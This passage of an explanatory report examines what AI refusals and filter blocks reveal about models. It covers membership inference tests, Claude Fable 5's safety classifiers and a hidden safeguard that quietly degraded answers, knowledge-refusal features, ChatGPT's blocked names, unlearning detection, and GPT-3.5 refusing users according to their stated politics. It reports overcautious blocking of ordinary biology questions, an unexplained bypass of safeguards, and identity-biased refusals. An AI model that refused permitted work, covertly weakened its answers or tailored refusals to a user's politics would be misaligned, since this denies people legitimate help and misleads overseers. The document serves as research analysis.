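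Many early successes in detecting training data came from flawed tests. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after January 2023 as non-training documents. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) recounts that a simple word-counting program identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging only 5% of the newer ones. It did this without consulting the language model, by detecting changes in what people write about.

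Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking a model partway through training and comparing text it had already processed with text it would process later. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the two groups differed only by chance. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods did significantly better than guessing at telling the groups apart.

Methods that use more computation have had some success. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models for comparison. Their method beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

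Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest test so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers had published the training data and its exact order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the data. The developers' version of the model, trained on the same data apart from the insertions, served as the control.

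Even with this twin for comparison, which no real outsider would have, one appearance in the data was rarely enough to identify a document. The main method had an AUC of 0.767. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the documents outside the data, it caught only 3.8% of those inside. At that threshold, about 79% of the flagged documents would actually be in the data if half of all candidates were, but only about 4% would be if one in a hundred were. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4%. The method also caught most scientific papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times.

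The experiment also shows how easily someone could mistake a model's familiarity with a subject for evidence that it was trained on a particular document. The altered model became better at predicting scientific papers the researchers had never inserted, and this general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from inserting a particular paper.

Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs with the twin for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at the 5% significance level. They needed 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from just before the final stage. The tqdm experiment has the same advantage because its estimate depends on a pattern across many commits.

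These methods need token probabilities, which chatbots often don't provide. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods using only the generated text were largely ineffective against pretrained models. It proposed a new text-only method that performed about as well as methods with access to the probabilities, though Wang and colleagues found that those methods perform poorly too.

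It may also be unclear whether a text counts as being in the data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with one that was, and that a paraphrase may preserve sensitive information without matching the original. The same question arises when a filter uses fuzzy matching.

The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples developers use to adapt a model after its general training. Refusal training is one kind of fine-tuning, so its examples may be easier to detect than a web page the model processed once.

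## The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with unusually strict outer filters, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable's filters are classifiers that judge what a request is about, whereas Copilot's filter compares text with a stored index. Anthropic has published a good deal about how Fable's filters work and has changed them several times, so outsiders can check some of what they infer from blocked requests.

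### What the classifiers check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four topics that can trigger a block: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, "distillation" (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one), and the development of frontier AI models.

The cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a *probe* screens all traffic. The probe is a small classifier that reads Fable's internal activations instead of the text of the conversation. Second, a separate language model checks anything the probe flags as suspicious. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

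The checks cover everything Fable reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A harmless question can therefore fail them because of text the user never typed.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model from the company's Opus series, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so a researcher who asks a long series of questions in one conversation could end up testing the wrong model. In the programming interface, a flagged request fails unless the developer has set up an automatic switch. The response to a failed request includes a category for the refusal, which is much more informative than an apology that could have come from any layer of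 the system.

The switch also makes refusals harder to count, because the user still gets an answer, but from a different model. In Anthropic's tests, with the classifiers and switching active, Fable refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. That figure presumably excludes prompts that Opus answered, so it does not measure how often the classifiers stopped Fable from responding. From here on, a "block" means that a classifier stopped Fable from responding, whether or not another model took over.

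### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits the damage when someone finds a narrow way around a classifier, because the request that gets through may be one of the probably harmless ones.

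Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores every request. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and each set of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Block scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |

Both rows have the same separation, $d' = 2$, and differ only in the threshold for blocking. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about one blocked request in 500 is harmful at the lower threshold. A block under such a policy is very weak evidence that any person or model considered that particular request dangerous.

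Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at launch the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate depends heavily on what people ask. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks, the classifiers blocked Fable in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the work in those trials.

### How the boundary moved

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

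Anthropic later narrowed what the biology classifier blocks. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it launched Fable with "almost all biology queries blocked" so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology-related switches to another model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

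It is not quite clear what the 85% measures. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related switches, while *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither page gives the block rate before or after the change.

A fall of this size could also come from a higher bar, a better classifier or both. In the invented example, an 85% cut would lower the share of harmless requests blocked from 50% to 7.5%. If only the bar rose, the classifier would catch about 71% of harmful requests instead of 98%. To keep catching 98%, it would need a $d'$ of about 3.4 instead of 2. Anthropic says the classifier improved and still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it catches. Someone who tested only harmless questions could not tell whether the classifier had improved or just become more permissive.

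Fable 5.1, the next version, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the expected drop came from a new policy that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. The basic arrangement was still in place for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for less restrictive safeguards.

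### A test with 120 questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is an outsider's attempt to measure the classifiers' false positives. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question to Fable in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. It recorded a block whenever Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy. The tester then put the same questions to Opus 4.8.

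| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

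One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in a population of giraffes.

This is weak evidence. The write-up has no named author or date, although its results fit the period before the August update. The tester asked each question only once, in one wording. The method is clear enough for someone else to follow, but nobody can now repeat the original measurement because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and has changed since. Repeated probing also costs money, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

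Some of the differences between subjects are nevertheless too large to be luck. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, and none of the 60 in the other four subjects. Anthropic later admitted that it had blocked almost all biology requests, which supports the tester's finding, much as the list from LAION supported the guesses about the image filter.

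The test's most striking claim is less secure. The tester emphasised that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which seemed to be the more dangerous subject. Of the 30 questions in those two subjects, four got through, and all four were about virology. If the subject made no difference, the chance of that, worked out as for the swimsuit pictures, would be

$$\binom{15}{4}\Big/\binom{30}{4}\approx 0.05$$

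The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, is about 0.10. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, and the true rates could well be equal. The tester had also planned to compare virology with three neighbouring subjects, and high-school biology gave the most extreme result of the three. Together, the three had 32 blocks out of 45, or 71%, against 73% for virology.

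Even if the difference were real, it could reflect how much biology each question contained rather than how dangerous the classifier rated it. The tester presumed that the classifier targeted virology, but at launch it targeted nearly all biology. Some virology questions may be about public health or the history of an epidemic, and so contain less biology than a school biology question about how cells release energy.

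The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the sample is small enough that the 95% interval for the true block rate extends to about 8%.

Single exam questions do not test what the cybersecurity classifier was built to block, so the result for computer security does not show that the classifier was lenient. Anthropic has since published a list of what it should and should not block, which puts education and textbook knowledge among the harmless uses. The classifier is meant to block activities such as writing malware and breaking into systems. The company also weighted its training data towards long tasks in which a model works by itself. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in browser software, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

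### What the blocks reveal about Fable

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, which rules out a faulty script or a problem with the wording. The tester also concluded that Fable's classifiers were responsible for every block. But Opus 4.8 has different weights and safeguards, so its answers can't show what Fable would have done without the classifiers. The right control is Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, but most outsiders can't access it.

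Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 provide some of the missing evidence. With the safeguards off, it refused 0.03% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. It also answered 94.1% of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly, so it refused at most about 6% of them. The tester used different questions, but these results make it unlikely that the underlying model would have refused every high-school biology question, so the tester was probably right about the cause.

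Anthropic describes the August update as a change to the classifier, not to Fable. If biology blocks fell by 85% while Fable's weights stayed the same, learned associations in those weights cannot by themselves explain the blocks that disappeared. They also cannot by themselves explain why harmless coding requests began to fail more often in July, when the model was unchanged.

The pattern of blocks therefore mainly reflects the filter's rule. At launch, the filter restricted nearly all of biology and much of chemistry and medicine, and its threshold for blocking was low. Anthropic chose both the restricted area and the threshold as a matter of policy. The blocked giraffe question is not evidence that Fable itself connects natural selection with biological weapons.

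The cybersecurity classifier is a partial exception, because its first stage is a probe that reads Fable's activations. If Fable represents ordinary debugging and hostile hacking in similar ways, the probe would tend to confuse them too, and a false positive would partly reflect an association inside the model. Outsiders can't separate this from the effects of the probe's training examples or of the second classifier, but someone with white-box access might be able to. Anthropic trained another probe on the same data, using the activations of Opus 4.8, for a public competition to find weaknesses in the safeguards. Requests on which the two probes disagree would be a good place to look for associations specific to Fable.

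Asking Fable is a more direct way to learn how it judges a request. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic now uses to find misuse. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for the model to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and what kind of harm it might cause. Fable flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That classifier was not one of those that block requests, so the figures don't measure how often Fable would agree with a block. A model's stated judgement may also differ from the associations that shape its answers.

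### Safeguards that users could not see

Everything so far depends on the user knowing that a block has happened. At launch, users were not shown this for one of the four topics, frontier AI development. The original system card said that requests related to it would trigger a safeguard that was "not visible to the user". Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively.

Anthropic has since replaced the passage, though Willison (2026) and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted it at the time. It named three possible methods:

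- changing the prompt before Fable reads it
- adding a *steering vector*, which pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, much as a shift along the refusal direction does
- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but not when it was acting. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and it drew criticism within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

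Anthropic reversed course late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Under the revised system card, Anthropic handles the topic like the other three, so its apps visibly send flagged requests to an Opus model. Understanding AI still considered Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's.

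An audit based on refusals can't detect a hidden intervention because the altered answer looks like an ordinary one. A researcher who counted refusals would have found none for these requests and concluded that they were permitted.

The researcher could try to measure the quality of the answers instead, but that takes far more work. Suppose Fable normally completes 60% of a set of tasks and the hidden safeguard lowers this to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, one would need about

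$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

tasks with the safeguard and as many without it. A visible block takes a single request to notice. The comparison also needs a version of Fable that is known to be unaltered, which again means Mythos 5. Comparing flagged requests with similar unflagged ones would not be enough, since the flagged ones might simply be harder.

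Random sampling would probably miss the problem. If 0.03% of requests trigger the safeguard, a random sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing no such requests.

A hidden intervention can also mislead people who are not studying refusals. Someone who asked Fable how to build a system for training large models, and got a poor answer, might have concluded that the model had learned little about the subject. The visible switch to Opus prevents this mistake when a classifier flags a request. Users still have to trust Anthropic that nothing else is changing their answers without notice.

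## Refusals about people and things the model does not know

The classifiers on Fable 5 blocked requests because of their subject. A model may also decline because it doesn't recognise the person or thing in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) calls this *knowledge refusal*, where the stated reason is a lack of information rather than safety. Such refusals are more promising evidence about training than a block by an outer classifier, because they seem to draw on something the base model had already learned.

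### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 complete facts about them. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. This sorting is rough, since a model can correctly guess a fact about an obscure person or fail to recall one about a famous person.

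They then searched the model's activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, is a direction in the activations, and many features are active only on one recognisable kind of text. To find features for unfamiliar names, the researchers gave each one a score

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

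where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. This rules out a feature that works only for films.

In the smaller Gemma, the top-ranked feature for unfamiliar names was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The corresponding feature for familiar names was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and Michael Jordan.

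To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown items. It declined to answer some of them without any intervention, and almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. This result is the most convincing, because the vector added in the other experiments was about twice as long as the activations it changed, and such a large change can disturb a model in many ways. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

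The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Refusal training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new response. If so, "I don't know who that is" partly reflects what the model learned from general text.

The "unknown" feature also affects recall. Later parts of the network normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the feature reduced this attention, even for names the model had learned about.

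### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarises the mechanism as "known entity" features suppressing a default refusal. The researchers compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When given an unfinished sentence about which sport Batkin plays, Haiku filled in "pickleball", as a base model would, but it apologised and declined when asked the same thing as a question in a conversation.

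In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers. Strengthening the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for the familiar name Jordan sometimes made it respond with words suggesting uncertainty.

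One intervention, strengthening the "unknown name" features, did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues did get Gemma to decline a question about a famous player this way, but their near-100% figure comes only from questions about unknown items, so it is less certain that an "unfamiliar" signal can override real familiarity. The Anthropic researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

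The mechanism explains a common kind of error, in which a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has no reliable fact to give. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous for his work on neural networks, it named a celebrated paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, Haiku declined.

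The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The default push towards declining is 5, familiarity subtracts from it, and the model declines if the result is above zero.

| Question | Familiarity | Net push | Can the model recall the fact? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | 9 | −4 | Yes | Correct answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 6 | −1 | No | Confident error |
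| Michael Batkin's sport | 1 | +4 | No | Refusal |
| A paper by an obscure author | 3 | +2 | Yes | Needless refusal |

The model refuses based on whether a name is familiar, which is only a proxy for whether it has learned the answer. It can therefore refuse when it has learned the fact and answer when it hasn't. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more directly related to errors, but it was only a modest predictor, with an AUC of 0.73 for telling wrong answers from right ones.

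### Little exposure or failed recall

When a chatbot responds to a name with "I don't know who that is", the simplest explanation is that its training text had little about the person. Ferrando and colleagues tested something close to this with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often.

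But the signal depends on how the name is written, so one odd spelling can make a celebrity seem unknown to the model. A refusal is also poor evidence for membership inference, since the training data may have included a few web pages about someone without making the name familiar. And some refusals depend more on the type of question than on the name. An older Gemma model declined almost every question about basketball players, so a refusal about one player would not have shown whether the model recognized that player. Because of these refusals, the researchers had to leave players out of their study of errors.

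The model may also have stored the fact but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them. The main limit was recall, which the paper tested by rewording questions and reversing their direction (asking for a book's author, say, or for the book an author wrote). Suppose a model has encoded 95 of 100 such facts, can recall 80 of them, and declines the other 20 questions. Fifteen of its 20 refusals would then concern facts it has stored. For private individuals, most refusals could easily concern facts the model has not stored.

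Repeating a question may not get a model to produce an answer it has learned. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared what models generate with how they rank candidate answers internally. For 9% of the questions, the internal ranking put the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An outsider can't see that ranking but can ask the model to choose from a list of possible answers. If a model declines an open question about each of 40 obscure people but picks the right profession from four options for 25 of them, it must have learned something about many of them, because guessing would get only about 10 right.

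Asking a model whether it knows someone is less reliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model answered "yes" every time on a logic task, even though its output scores separated valid conclusions from invalid ones quite well.

### Whether refusals track errors

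In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) judge a refusal by whether the model would have got the question wrong. They let 16 models decline factual questions, then asked the declined questions again with an instruction to answer everything. The second pass directly measures whether the models tend to get those questions wrong when they have to answer.

Their *Refusal Index* is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if every increase in the chance of error comes with an increase in the chance of refusal, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Since each pass gives only one response per question, the researchers model the two hidden probabilities with a joint normal distribution and find the correlation $\rho$ that best fits the counts.

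Take a model that declines 100 of 200 questions. When it has to answer those 100, it gets 75 wrong. It gets 25 of the other 100 wrong. The share of all questions that it both declined and got wrong is 75/200 = 0.375. Because exactly half the questions drew a refusal and exactly half an error, the fit has a simple form:

$$\rho=\sin\!\big(2\pi(0.375-0.25)\big)\approx0.71,\qquad \text{Refusal Index}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}\approx0.69$$

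That is a fairly strong correlation, and still a quarter of the refusals concerned questions the model could answer.

Pan and colleagues found that even accurate models could be unreliable at refusing questions they didn't know the answer to. A model's family, meaning the line of models from one company, predicted how well it did this better than its size did. Models also did worse when the text supplied with a question was noisy and lacked the answer.

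They also used different instructions to make models decline more or less often. On a set of short factual questions, the instructions changed the refusal rate by an average of 0.98 across five models, on their normalised scale, and the Refusal Index by only 0.07. The 0.07 understates how much the index changed, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. The average change regardless of direction was about 0.18, and for Gemma-3-12B it was 0.42.

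A chatbot that often says it doesn't know may just have cautious instructions. For an outsider, comparing two names within one chatbot is therefore safer than comparing one name across two chatbots, which also differ in their training and instructions.

### The name David Mayer

A chatbot may fail to output a name for reasons unrelated to what its model knows. Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not output the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which any prompt containing the name produced an error message and ended the chat. So did a prompt that gave the name's letters in reverse and asked ChatGPT to read the name. Only a correct answer would have contained the name in normal order, so a filter was probably checking the output. If so, the model could produce the name, but the filter blocked it.

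Users proposed several explanations. Some thought the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Others remembered a theatre professor called David Mayer, who had trouble transferring money and travelling because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not discuss the professor. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reported that the company blamed a tool for mistakenly flagging the name for privacy protection and fixed the error within days.

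The fix showed that the block had been hiding a bland answer. According to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT now replied that the name was fairly common and asked which David Mayer the user meant. It could not explain the earlier failure and said it could normally mention any name. A model usually has no access to the rules of an outer filter, so its own account of a block is poor evidence of the cause.

Five other names still caused errors: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. One theory was that the list came from the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by Turley and Zittrain. 404 Media tested this theory by trying the names of other writers the lawsuit cites, and none caused an error. This was a good use of concept probing, although 404 Media does not say how many names it tried.

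The known histories suggest a different reason. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery, and he took legal action. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a law professor, and attributed it to a newspaper article that did not exist. Both errors resemble the one about Karpathy, but their consequences were much worse. The names may have been familiar enough to get past the default refusal even though the model lacked the facts, in which case the block would be a sign of that gap. Nobody has published a trace of those answers, though. Zittrain also said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and nobody has explained Faber's inclusion, so the names may not all have been blocked for the same reason.

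Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI handled his request by blocking his name. A language model has no record of a person that a developer could simply delete, so filtering a name takes less work than changing the model.

### Knowledge removed on purpose

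*Unlearning* means training a model further so that it loses specific knowledge and keeps the rest. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, investigated whether outsiders can tell that a developer has done this. The usual method needs a "forget" set $D_f$ and a "retain" set $D_r$, and looks for weights

$$\theta_u=\arg\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

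The first term penalises the model for keeping the unwanted knowledge, the second for getting worse at everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues tested two versions, RMU and NPO. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set by pulling them towards a fixed random direction. NPO trains the model away from its original responses to that material.

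The researchers applied both unlearning methods to four open models, using a forget set of hazardous knowledge. For each model, they collected responses from the original and unlearned versions and trained a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifiers did this easily when the questions were about the hazardous subjects. Questions unrelated to the removed knowledge were a harder test, but the classifiers were still over 90% accurate in many settings.

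For RMU, however, that level of accuracy mostly required the model's internal activations. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)* list the results for classifiers that saw only the text, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Unrelated exam questions | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 65% |
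| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79% | 68% |
| Yi-34B | 96% | 87% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Their text results support this only loosely. The largest model scores far above the others, but the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scores above the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and because the four models come from four developers, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences. The unlearning method matters at least as much as size. NPO damages a model more broadly, and according to Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, it was detectable from text alone 99% to 100% of the time, even in Zephyr-7B.

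An outsider would be in a weaker position. The classifier needs sample responses from both versions of a model, and companies rarely release the version from before unlearning. Half of its training examples also have to be about the removed subject. When the other half, which covers general subjects, was left out, its accuracy on unrelated questions to LLaMA fell to between 52% and 55%. A classifier trained on one model sometimes works on another, but the one trained on LLaMA transferred poorly. The classifiers had also only compared original models with unlearned ones, so they might react to fine-tuning done for other purposes.

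It is also easier to detect that unlearning took place than to identify what the developer removed. Paper Notes reports just over 70% accuracy in identifying forgotten items. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) reached up to 99% across 258 models in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. But an earlier version of the work by Mou shows that this accuracy depended on access to the weights, and that black-box methods barely beat guessing.

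A polite "I don't know who that is" is still unlikely to be a sign of unlearning. Models treated with these methods often produce incoherent text about the removed subject, so garbled answers about one person and fluent answers about similar people would be more suspicious. A developer could, however, train the model afterwards to decline smoothly. Even then, the refusal would not prove that the knowledge was gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that a small amount of further training could restore a model's original behaviour, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the information without erasing it.

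## How ChatGPT's refusals changed with the user's described identity

A model's refusal can depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. Researchers can test this with concept probing, by changing only the description of the user. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) is the clearest attempt to infer a model's associations this way. It uses the pattern of refusals to estimate what politics the model attributes to each user. Li, Chen and Saphra tested GPT-3.5 in June 2024. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still worth understanding.

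### The experiment

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write short biographies in which invented users, or *personas*, introduce themselves. It wrote five for each of 43 groups: three age ranges, four ethnic groups, women and men, liberals and conservatives, and fans of each of the 32 teams in the NFL, the main American football league. Each conversation began with one of these biographies, and the persona then made a request.

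Of the 105 requests, 30 asked for a radical conservative policy, such as arming all teachers, and 30 asked for a radical liberal one, such as abolishing private healthcare. The other 45 concerned subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as how to import a plant that is hard to find legally. The researchers looked for requests that GPT-3.5 refused only some of the time. They tried each request ten times with each of 215 biographies, for a total of 225,750 trials.

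GPT-3.5 tended to refuse political requests that the user would probably disagree with:

| Request | Refusal rate for conservative personas | Refusal rate for liberal personas |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal policy | 68% | 40% |

This pattern does not show up in total refusals, which average 56% for conservative personas and 58% for liberal ones across both kinds of policy.

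For some requests, GPT-3.5 refused liberal and conservative personas at very different rates. It refused to write a policy for arming teachers in 37 of 50 tries for liberal personas and in none for conservative ones. It refused to draft a proposal for unrestricted, publicly funded abortion in 2 of 50 tries for liberal personas and 32 of 50 for conservative ones.

Borderline requests make the test sensitive, but they also make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The rise from 44% to 76% is a fourfold increase in the odds of refusal. The same increase would raise a 1% refusal rate to only about 4%.

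### Guardrail conservatism

Li and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3.5 treated other personas more like declared conservatives or more like declared liberals. They call their measure *guardrail conservatism*, a guardrail being their word for whatever makes the model refuse. It takes four steps:

1. List the persona's refusal rate for each request.
2. Make the same list for the average conservative persona and for the average liberal one.
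3. Calculate the correlation of the persona's list with each of the two averages.
4. Subtract the liberal correlation from the conservative one.

In symbols, if $r_p$ is the persona's list of refusal rates, the score is

$$G(p)=\operatorname{corr}(r_p,\bar r_{\text{con}})-\operatorname{corr}(r_p,\bar r_{\text{lib}})$$

A positive score means that the persona's refusals look more like those of conservatives. Here is an example with three requests and invented numbers:

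| Request | Average conservative | Average liberal | New persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conservative policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A liberal policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A policy that GPT-3.5 usually refuses to write for anyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after subtracting each list's own mean. All three columns have a mean of 0.6, so the lists become (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, −0.4, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3). The new persona's correlation with the conservative average is

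$$\frac{0.12+0+0.06}{\sqrt{0.18}\,\sqrt{0.24}}\approx 0.87$$

Its correlation with the liberal average is 0, because the products −0.06, 0 and 0.06 sum to 0. The score is therefore 0.87, and the model treats this persona much like a conservative.

Subtracting the means removes any general difference in caution. If GPT-3.5 refused the new persona 10 points more often on every request, the score would still be 0.87. But correlation also ignores the size of the differences between a persona's refusal rates, so the score shows which pattern the refusals resemble but not how strongly the persona affected them. A persona with rates of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 would get the same 0.87, even though ten tries are too few to tell those rates apart.

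### Age, ethnicity and football

By this measure, GPT-3.5 treated older personas as more conservative than younger ones, and men as more conservative than women. It treated White personas as the most conservative ethnic group and Black personas as the least, with Hispanic and Asian-American personas in between. Surveys of American voters show the same broad pattern.

The scores for individual Hispanic and Asian-American personas also seemed to follow finer political differences:

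| Hispanic persona | Score | Asian-American persona | Score |
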